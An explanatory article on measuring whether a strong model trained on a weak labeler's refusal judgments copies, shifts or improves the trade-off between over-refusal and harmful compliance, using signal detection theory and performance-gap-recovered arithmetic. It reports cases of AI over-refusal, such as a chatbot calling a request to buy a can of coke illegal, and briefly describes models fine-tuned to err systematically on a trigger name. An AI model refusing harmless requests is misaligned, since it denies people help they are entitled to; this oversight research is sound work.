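# Measuring whether a strong student copies, shifts or improves its labeler's safety trade-off

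## Weak labelers, strong students and the two errors of a refusal policy

Weak-to-strong training means training a more capable machine-learning model on the judgments of a less capable one. Researchers study it mainly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are interested in it because people already supply many of the judgments used to train these models, and may one day have to supply them for models that understand the material better than they do.

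Such judgments teach a chatbot, among other things, when to refuse. A model can err by refusing requests that deserve an answer or by answering requests that don't. A weak judge makes both kinds of mistake, so both enter the labels, and the stronger model trained on them ends up with some balance of its own between the two.

The *labeler* is the less capable model, or person, whose judgments serve as training labels. The *student* is the more capable model that learns from them. A *gold label* is a judgment that experimenters treat as correct and obtain without the labeler's help. The *ceiling model* is a second copy of the more capable model, trained on gold labels instead of the labeler's. Its score shows how well that model can do with good supervision.

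### The experiment, step by step

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). It starts from pretrained models, which have learned to predict large amounts of text but have not been trained for the specific task. Further training on a specific task is called fine-tuning. For a task with yes-or-no answers, the procedure runs as follows.

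1. The experimenters split the training examples into two halves and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the gold labels of the first half. This model becomes the labeler.
2. The labeler judges the examples in the second half, which it has never seen. Its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
3. The experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the student, and it sees no gold labels during training.
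4. They fine-tune the same large pretrained model again, from its original state, on gold labels. This is the ceiling model.

The experimenters then give all three models the same test and score the answers against gold labels. Suppose the task is to decide whether a chatbot should refuse a request. The small model would learn from requests that careful reviewers had sorted into harmful and harmless, and would then label a new batch on its own. The large model would learn only from the small model's labels for that batch.

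In the original study, Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half of the data so that the labeler would not be labeling near-copies of its training examples. The weak labels on the language tasks were probabilities, so they included the labeler's confidence in each answer. The test sets had equal numbers of both answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

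### Why a small model stands in for a person

Developers steer current chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. Models that exceed their human supervisors in all areas are not available to experiment on, so the design uses a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the more capable system.

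The substitution has a large practical advantage. People can still judge the tasks, so the experimenters can check what the student learned against gold labels that it never saw. In the situation the experiment imitates, there would be no gold labels and no ceiling model.

The student could outperform its labeler because a large pretrained model may already contain most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task it is. But training rewards the student for agreeing with the labeler even when the labeler is wrong, so it could also learn the labeler's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls it counterintuitive that students nonetheless do more than imitate.

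Burns and colleagues named two ways the analogy fails, both of which could make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say because they train on human writing, whereas a large model today has had little chance to learn a particular small model's habits. Human errors may therefore be easier to copy than a small model's errors. Second, the strong models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, done at a human level, and knowledge acquired in another way might be harder to draw out. The first problem seems especially relevant to refusals, since a model that has read many people's opinions about dangerous topics has also had many chances to learn where people are overcautious.

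### Performance gap recovered

To summarize an experiment in one number, Burns and colleagues divided the student's gain over the labeler by the ceiling model's gain over the labeler. They called the result the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − labeler's score) ÷ (ceiling model's score − labeler's score)

If a labeler answers 60% of test questions correctly, a student 70% and a ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A student that matches its labeler has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1. PGR can also fall outside that range. In the same example, a student at 55% would have a PGR of −0.25.

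PGR divides by the gap between the labeler's score and the ceiling model's, so it is unreliable when that gap is small. If the labeler scores 78% and the ceiling model 80%, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5, and chance can easily produce a change that size on a small test set. PGR also doesn't measure which questions a model gets right. A student with a PGR of 0 may have reproduced the labeler's answers exactly or made the same number of entirely different mistakes.

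The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, including tests of common sense, ethics and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the median was closer to 25%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised that median to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest labelers and could exceed 40% when labeler and student were close in size.

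The weakest results came from ChatGPT reward modeling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A reward model predicts which of two responses a human rater would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Of the three settings, this is the closest to how real assistants are trained, although a student's accuracy at predicting preferences in general does not measure safety.

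Later work has improved greatly on those figures for small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a labeler with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion, and tested them on judging which of two chat responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a total of 800 hours searching for better methods and reached 0.97. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the study, reports that the best of these methods also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on checking code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which they could not distinguish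 from noise. A high PGR on one pair of models and one dataset therefore may not carry over to others.

All of these experiments score a model by the share of its answers that are right. That is a reasonable summary for chess moves, but for refusal decisions it doesn't distinguish refusing harmless requests from complying with harmful ones.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

A *refusal policy* is a model's pattern of refusing some requests and complying with others. Such a policy can fail in two ways.

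The first error is *over-refusal*, in which the model declines a request that it could have answered safely. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot where to buy a can of coke. The model replied that the request was harmful and illegal and that it could not explain how to obtain illegal substances. Other safe requests are closer to harmful ones. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a small shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The answer could also help a thief, but the question can be answered safely and usefully, so a refusal counts as an error.

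The second error is *harmful compliance*, in which the model gives real help with a request it should have refused. For example, a chatbot might produce a workable plan when someone asks for help robbing a bank.

The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful help. The two rates have different denominators, so measuring both requires a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones.

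A model can avoid giving any harmful help by refusing everything, or avoid over-refusing by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues therefore included both safe and unsafe prompts in their test. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing them, so "kill a Python process" (a programmer's phrase for stopping a program) has a counterpart about killing a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral 7B fully refused under 1% of them, but it complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested. Testing only the safe prompts would have made Mistral look much better than Llama 2.

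The tension also appears in training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had one group of workers choose the more helpful of two responses, and had workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior choose the more harmful one. Models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance when tested on the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved the problem, but the worse-than-chance results show that a judge that is good at one task can easily be systematically wrong at the other.

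### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In this version of the worked example, the task is to decide whether to refuse a request. The test contains 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and a response is correct if the model answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the three students represent possible outcomes of the same experiment.

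| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Student A | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Student B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Student C | 10% | 50% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Ceiling model | 20% | 20% | 80% | 1 |

All three students have recovered half of the gap, but they are not interchangeable for deployment. Student B refuses half of all harmless requests, more than its labeler did. Student C is pleasant to use but gives harmful help on half of the requests it should refuse, which is also worse than its labeler. Accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake into a single total, from which they cannot be separated.

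An unequal mix of requests makes matters worse. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a model that never refuses anything scores 99%.

Neither error rate can be reliably inferred from the other. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical ordering). *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Llama-3-8B refused about 11% of harmless requests and gave harmful help on 0.3% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused about 41% and gave harmful help on nearly 12%. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they do not directly contradict each other, but together they rule out a general formula for calculating one rate from the other. We also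 learn little from seeing a model refuse more harmful requests than before, because it may simply have become more likely to refuse everything, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

The rates also depend heavily on the requests used. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless requests. An over-refusal rate of 2% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it, and a labeler and its student can be compared fairly only on the same requests.

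### The balance that the student inherits

Every labeler's labels reflect some balance between the two errors, whether or not anyone chose it. A small model that reacts to alarming words will mark many harmless requests as harmful, so the student will train on labels that lean toward refusal. But the student may also have learned in pretraining that a question about building a weapon in Minecraft is about a video game.

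Burns and colleagues found that students pick up some of their labelers' mistakes, but overall accuracy cannot show whether those were mostly mistakes of caution or of permissiveness. Theory gives some reason to expect the labeler's influence to last. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a pattern in which the student first improves and then stalls at a level that depends on the labeler's bias, though they analyzed performance in general and not refusals. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of linear learners, the labeler's own accuracy does not determine what the student inherits. In one example, two sets of labelers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest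 part of the labelers' error.

We therefore can't predict the student's error rates from the labeler's alone, even if we measure both kinds of error. For example, if we know that a labeler refuses 40 of every 100 harmless requests and helps with 10 of every 100 harmful ones, we still don't know how often a stronger model that learns from it will make each error.

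## What it means to copy, shift or improve a trade-off

Suppose a student refuses more harmless requests than its labeler and helps with fewer harmful ones. The student may be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only refuse more readily. To find out which, experimenters need some account of how a model comes to refuse a request.

Signal detection theory applies wherever someone has to sort cases into two types. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how well people detect a tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of juries. Instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

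### Discrimination and threshold

The theory assumes that each request gives a model some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some harmless requests look worse than some harmful ones. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds, and raising it makes the model refuse fewer. To refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, the model has to separate the two kinds better.

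Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this to refusals by treating harmful requests as the signal and refusal as the response. H is then the refusal rate on harmful requests, and FA (for "false alarm") is the over-refusal rate. The examples below assume that a model always either refuses or gives the help requested, so the harmful compliance rate is 100% minus H. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, however, about a third of the responses asked for clarification, and they counted these as non-refusals.

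Two formulas turn the rates into a measure of discrimination, d', and a measure of the threshold, c:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) ÷ 2

The function z gives the point on a normal distribution (a bell curve) below which a given share of the distribution lies, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the distribution lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

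A d' of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and a higher d' means it separates them better. The value of c is 0 when the two error rates are equal, negative when the model leans toward refusing, and positive when it leans toward complying.

### One labeler and its possible students

Suppose a labeler refuses 20% of harmless requests and helps with 20% of harmful ones. It refuses the other 80% of harmful requests, so H is 80%, d' is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c is 0. The table compares this labeler with five invented students.

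| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 20% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Copying student | 20% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Shifted student | 40% | 7.6% | 1.68 | −0.59 |
| Improved student | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Mixed student | 30% | 10% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Worse student | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

A student *copies* the trade-off if its d' and c both match the labeler's. It *shifts* the trade-off if c changes while d' stays the same, and *improves* it if d' rises. The mixed student combines a shift with an improvement.

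The shifted student has cut harmful compliance by more than half, but the labeler could have reached the same rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal with a lower threshold. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the shifted student's accuracy is 76.2%, lower than the labeler's 80%. Its results would look impressive only in a report that left out over-refusal.

The worse student is more cautious than the labeler but somewhat less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It refuses 40% of harmless requests and complies with 10% of harmful ones, whereas the labeler could have cut harmful compliance to 7.6% by refusing as many harmless requests. The worse student is easy to overlook because its harmful compliance rate is half the labeler's and the same as the improved student's.

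The mixed student and its labeler are both 80% accurate, so the student's PGR on accuracy would be 0 even though its discrimination is slightly better than the labeler's.

### How much of the change is better judgment?

For the mixed student, harmful compliance fell from 20% to 10% while over-refusal rose from 20% to 30%. Some of that fall must come from the extra refusals. The experimenters can find out how much by calculating what the labeler's harmful compliance would have been if it had also refused 30% of harmless requests.

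The set of best operating points that a model can reach by varying its threshold is its *frontier*. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a single d' determines the whole curve:

H = Φ(z(FA) + d')

Here Φ reverses z by turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. For the labeler at 30% over-refusal, z(FA) is −0.52. Adding 1.68 gives 1.16, and Φ(1.16) is 87.7%, so the labeler would have helped with 12.3% of harmful requests.

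So 7.7 points of the ten-point fall come from moving along the labeler's curve, from 20% to 12.3%. The other 2.3 points come from better discrimination. On a test with 200 harmful requests, 2.3 points is fewer than five requests, which could easily be due to chance.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the student first gained its extra discrimination at 20% over-refusal, harmful compliance would fall to 16.7%, and lowering the threshold would then reduce it to 10%. Discrimination would account for 3.3 points of the drop instead of 2.3. Comparing the two models at the student's over-refusal rate is the more useful convention, because it shows whether adjusting the labeler's threshold alone would have done as well for the same number of needless refusals.

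### Copying the rates and copying the mistakes

A student can match both of its labeler's error rates and still make entirely different mistakes. For example, on a test of 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, the labeler might wrongly refuse 20 harmless requests that use violent words innocently, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The student answers these requests but wrongly refuses 20 questions about medicine doses. The labeler also helps with 20 disguised scams, while the student helps with 20 disguised hacking requests. Both models have a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0.

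Comparing the student's answers with its labeler's won't reveal mistakes that the student repeats. In the example above, though, every mistake by either model produces a disagreement, so a person who checked the 80 disputed requests would find them all.

The simplest test is to count how often the student and its labeler agree. Burns and colleagues found that this agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its labeler only where the labeler was right, so the extra agreement must come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues also measured agreement separately on the questions the labeler got right and those it got wrong, which directly shows how often the student imitates errors.

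Raw agreement is still hard to interpret, since two accurate models will agree on most requests even if neither has learned from the other. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks with people, corrects for this with a measure called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance, and applies it to whether each answer was right or wrong:

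κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each wrongly refuse 20 of 100 harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 requests and both to be wrong on 4. They would therefore agree on 68% of the requests by chance.

| Mistakes in common | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
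| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two models are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on some fraction of the items and is right or wrong independently on the rest, kappa equals the fraction copied. A student that shares 12 mistakes with its labeler would thus behave like one that copied the labeler's result on half the items.

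Kappa is harder to interpret for a student that has improved, because a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go, as Klein and colleagues showed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, describes kappa as isolating which items a model fails, with the contribution of accuracy removed, but this separation is incomplete. Suppose the labeler made 20 wrong refusals and the improved student made 10, all inherited from the labeler. Kappa would be only 0.62, although the student had made no new mistakes. The share of the student's mistakes that the labeler also made, which is 100% here, is therefore worth reporting.

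Experimenters should also calculate kappa separately for harmless and harmful requests, because pooling them can make two models seem to share mistakes when they share only a tendency to refuse. For example, two models with the shifted student's rates would both make most of their mistakes on harmless requests. Pooling equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests would then give a kappa of 0.14, even if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

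Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. XSTest has fewer than 400 prompts of either kind, safe or unsafe, so an experiment using it could probably distinguish near-total copying from no copying, but not a kappa of 0.4 from one of 0.5.

### When the evidence has unequal spread

The formula for d' assumes that the amount of evidence follows a normal distribution for each kind of request, and that the two distributions have the same standard deviation. If either assumption fails, d' changes with the threshold even when the overlap between the distributions stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly suspect, and a single pair of error rates isn't enough to test it.

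Testing whether the distributions for harmful and harmless requests have equal standard deviations requires several operating points from the same model. If the distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for harmless requests divided by the one for harmful requests, so equal standard deviations give a slope of 1.

Earlier results give reason to expect a slope below 1. In human perception experiments, the evidence often varies more when a target is present than when it is absent, according to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*. Harmful requests might behave similarly, since they range from blatant to carefully disguised. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its answer as the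 evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and roughly 0.5 to 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions. Refusals may well have a different slope, but these results make it risky to assume a slope of 1.

The resulting error can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the labeler's slope is 0.6 and both its rates are still 20%. The following points all lie on its curve.

| Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | d' |
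|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.2% | 1.86 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.68 |
| 40% | 11.6% | 1.45 |

A student would appear to improve if it only became more permissive, and to get worse if it only became more cautious, even though its discrimination would be unchanged in both cases.

A variant of d' called d_a corrects for unequal spread. With s for the slope,

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

It equals 1.63 at all three points. But it requires an estimate of the slope, and experimenters can't safely use the labeler's slope for the student. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* checked each listener separately and showed one who met the equal-spread assumption and another who clearly violated it.

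### When harm has more than one dimension

Signal detection theory also assumes that the model combines all its information about a request into a single quantity, which it then compares with the threshold. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains this assumption for airport screeners looking for prohibited items. But requests can be harmful in different ways, and a model may be strict about one topic and lax about another.

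Suppose half of the test concerns drugs and half concerns fraud, and the labeler has a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0 on both. The student has the same d' on each topic, but its c is −0.59 for drugs and +0.59 for fraud. It therefore refuses 40% of harmless drug questions and 7.6% of harmless fraud questions, and complies with 7.6% of harmful drug questions and 40% of harmful fraud questions. Across the whole test, both error rates are 23.8%, which gives a d' of 1.43. This is lower than the labeler's d' only because the student's thresholds moved in opposite directions on the two topics, since it discriminates as well as the labeler on each.

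Calculating d' and c for each topic avoids this error but bases each estimate on fewer requests. Some evidence suggests that topics differ in difficulty. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict their own refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 were almost always right about hate speech but noticeably worse on weapons, whereas GPT-5.2 was right only 82.2% of the time about hate speech, its hardest topic. These results support checking topics separately, but they don't show how large the differences would be for refusals themselves, because predicting a refusal is a different task from deciding whether to refuse.

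The same study shows that results can depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 405B. The scoring rule could therefore determine whether a student that learned to decline part of a request and help with the rest appears to shift its trade-off.

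A change in c may also have nothing to do with attitudes to harm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the wording so that "no" meant using it. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to use the tool came almost entirely from a preference for answering "no". The same problem could arise when a student is asked a yes-or-no question about whether a request deserves a refusal, and reversing the question is an easy way to check.

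### Rates of zero or one

If a model refuses every harmful request in a test, H is 100%, and z(H) is infinite. Some correction is needed before d' can take a usable value. The usual choices are:

- The *log-linear* correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, separately for harmful and harmless requests. Its advocates recommend applying it to every model, whether or not a rate is extreme.
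- The *1/(2N)* correction changes only extreme rates. With N requests, it replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N).

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) corrections by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of settings. The log-linear correction usually had the smaller bias and always made d' too low on average, whereas the 1/(2N) correction could make it too high or too low. In one case with 100 trials and a very low threshold, the 1/(2N) correction gave an average d' of 0.56 when the true value was 1.

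Neither correction can replace data that wasn't collected. Suppose a student refuses all 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. With the log-linear correction, its d' is 3.41. If it refused all 1,000 harmful requests and 200 of 1,000 harmless ones, its d' would be 4.13. The observed rates are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the test. This problem will be common with models that almost never give harmful help, such as Llama-3-8B in the audit of 21 models. The labeler and student need to be tested on the same requests and scored with the same correction. Even then, a d' based on an extreme rate is better read as "high" than as a precise value.

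### Comparing whole curves

The definitions of copying, shifting and improving don't require d', only the two models' frontiers measured at several thresholds. A student has shifted if its operating point lies elsewhere on the labeler's frontier. It has improved if it helps with fewer harmful requests than the labeler would at the same over-refusal rate, and it has got worse if it helps with more. The area under the curve of H against FA summarizes discrimination over all thresholds without assuming normal distributions, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use.

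Sometimes a single point per model is enough to show an improvement. The improved student, at 10% and 10%, has lower rates of both errors than the labeler, a relation called *dominance*. Changing the labeler's threshold cannot lower both error rates at once, so the labeler could not match this student at any threshold, whatever the shape of its curve.

The mixed student doesn't dominate the labeler, so whether it improved the trade-off depends on an unmeasured part of the labeler's curve. With a slope of 1, the labeler would have reached 12.3% harmful compliance at the student's over-refusal rate. With a slope of 0.6, it would have reached only 15.1%, and better discrimination would account for about half of the student's ten-point fall. With a slope of 1.5, it would have reached 9.4%, slightly better than the student's 10%.

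Curves can also cross. Suppose a labeler with a slope of 1 and a student with a slope of 0.6 both refuse 20% of harmless requests and help with 20% of harmful ones. Their d' and c are identical, which looks like an exact copy, but their trade-offs differ at other thresholds. If both thresholds rise until the models refuse only 10% of harmless requests, the student helps with 28.2% of harmful ones and the labeler with 34.4%. If both thresholds fall until the models refuse 40%, the student helps with 11.6% and the labeler with 7.6%. The student is therefore better only for a developer who wants to refuse fewer than 20% of harmless requests.

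## Performance gap recovered with two objectives

Performance gap recovered (PGR) takes one score each from the labeler, the student and the ceiling model, and recent work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. A refusal policy has two error rates, so experimenters must either calculate PGR separately for each or combine them into one score first. This choice can determine whether the student appears better or worse than its labeler.

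The examples below reuse the five invented students and their labeler, which makes each error 20% of the time. They add a ceiling model that makes each error 5% of the time, which gives it a d' of 3.29 and a c of 0. The values for these models are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results.

### One PGR for each error

The simplest extension calculates PGR separately for over-refusal and harmful compliance:

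PGR for one error = (labeler's rate − student's rate) ÷ (labeler's rate − ceiling model's rate)

The shifted student cut harmful compliance from 20% to 7.6%, out of a possible fall of 15 points, so its PGR on harmful compliance is 12.4 ÷ 15 = 0.83. Its over-refusal rate rose from 20% to 40%, so its PGR on over-refusal is −20 ÷ 15 = −1.33. The last two columns of the table give PGR on accuracy for two different mixes of requests.

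| Student | PGR, harmful compliance | PGR, over-refusal | PGR, accuracy (50% harmful) | PGR, accuracy (90% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.83 | −1.33 | −0.25 | 0.61 |
| Improved | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Worse | 0.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 | 0.47 |

The improved, mixed and worse students all score 0.67 on harmful compliance, and the shifted student does better. An experimenter who measured only that error would pick the shifted student, which refuses 40% of harmless requests. Real training can produce more extreme cases. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained only for safety had the highest harmlessness score of the methods compared and the lowest helpfulness, because it refused most prompts.

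If the ceiling model beats the labeler on both errors, two positive PGRs mean that the student also beats the labeler on both. One positive and one negative PGR are ambiguous. The shifted, mixed and worse students all have this pattern, but their discrimination is respectively equal to, slightly better than and slightly worse than the labeler's.

The two PGRs also depend on the ceiling model's threshold. Suppose gold-label training had produced a more cautious ceiling model that refused 15% of harmless requests and helped with 1.2% of harmful ones, with the same d' of 3.29. The improved student's PGR would rise to 2 on over-refusal and fall to 0.53 on harmful compliance. The PGR of 2 would reflect only that the student refuses less readily than this ceiling model, since the student would still be much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

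No one seems to have published a pair of PGRs for a single student. The closest figures come from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama labeler and an 8-billion-parameter student, ordinary weak-to-strong training gave a PGR of 0.99 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 1.23 on its harmlessness data. However, these values come from two students, each trained and tested on one objective, so they don't show whether either student gave up one objective for the other. They also measure accuracy at choosing the better of two responses, not refusal rates. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) trained a single student on a weak model's harmlessness labels together with separate helpfulness supervision, and measured its generalization by test accuracy.

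PGR is easy to miscalculate when a lower score is better. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) reported average toxicity scores of 0.259 for the labeler, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. It gave the PGR as 0.373, which is actually the share of the gap that the student failed to recover. The paper's own formula gives 0.63.

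### Accuracy and the mix of requests

PGR on accuracy avoids having two numbers, but its value depends on how many of the test requests are harmful. If that share is p, the shifted student's PGR is:

accuracy PGR = (p × 12.4 − (1 − p) × 20) ÷ 15

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the student's PGR is −0.25. When 90% of the requests are harmful, the same student has an accuracy of 89.2%, compared with the labeler's 80%, and a PGR of 0.61. Its PGR becomes positive once harmful requests make up more than about 62% of the test.

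Even the worse student, which discriminates less well than its labeler, gets a PGR of 0.47 on the test with 90% harmful requests. Only the copying and improved students keep the same PGR when the share of harmful requests changes, because each has the same PGR for both errors.

Test designers choose this mix for reasons mostly unrelated to how people use a chatbot. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets by dropping examples of the more common answer whenever it made up over 55% of the total. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts for their safety experiment, so 56% were unsafe. On a test with that mix, the shifted student's PGR would be −0.12, about half as far below zero as on a balanced test.

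In the experiment, a small version of GPT-2 labeled prompts as safe or unsafe for a medium-sized version. The labeler scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.181. Separate error rates on safe and unsafe prompts for all three models would show which error the student reduced and let readers calculate PGR for any other mix of the two prompt types.

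### Weighting the two errors

Accuracy weights the two error rates by the share of each kind of request in the test set. Experimenters can instead choose weights that reflect how often each kind of request occurs in use and how bad each error is.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's requests are harmful, and its developer considers one harmful answer as bad as ten needless refusals. Per 100 requests, harmful compliance has a weight of 1 × 10 = 10 and over-refusal a weight of 99. With these weights, the shifted student's weighted PGR is −1.14. It would be positive only if the developer considered a harmful answer at least about 160 times as bad as a needless refusal. That ratio may be reasonable for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for a rude joke.

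A weighted PGR is thus useful for a particular decision if it is reported with its weights, but it is poor evidence of what a student learned. A positive value can come from a shift in the direction the weights favor or from better discrimination, and another developer could reasonably choose different weights and get the opposite sign for the same student.

The result also depends on whether experimenters weight the error rates before calculating PGR or calculate a PGR for each objective and weight those. The two methods agree in the main example only because both gaps are 15 points. With the more cautious ceiling model, the gaps are 5 points for over-refusal and 18.8 for harmful compliance. The shifted student's PGR on the equally weighted error rates is −0.32, but the plain average of its two PGRs is −1.67. The plain average counts each point of over-refusal almost four times as much as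 a point of harmful compliance because it divides over-refusal by a smaller gap. Weighting the rates before dividing avoids this.

### PGR on discrimination

Using d' as the score removes the threshold from the comparison. The labeler's d' is 1.68 and the ceiling model's is 3.29, so the improved student, at 2.56, recovers 0.55 of the gap. The mixed student recovers 0.08 and the shifted student recovers none, which matches how those students were built.

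PGR can also be computed from the area under the curve of H against FA instead of from d'. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, the area equals Φ(d' ÷ √2), which is 0.883 for the labeler and 0.990 for the ceiling model. The improved student's PGR is then 0.77 and the mixed student's is 0.15, both noticeably higher than with d'. The area cannot exceed 1, so equal steps in d' add less and less to it, and a student that has covered half the distance from labeler to ceiling in d' has covered most of the distance in area. Two studies of identical students could therefore report PGRs of 0.55 and 0.77 if the first used d' and the second used the area.

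Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reported PGRs based on this area in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, though for a different problem. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity. A probe trained on Bob's labels set the bottom of the gap, and one trained on correct labels set the top. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap on Bob's hard ones.

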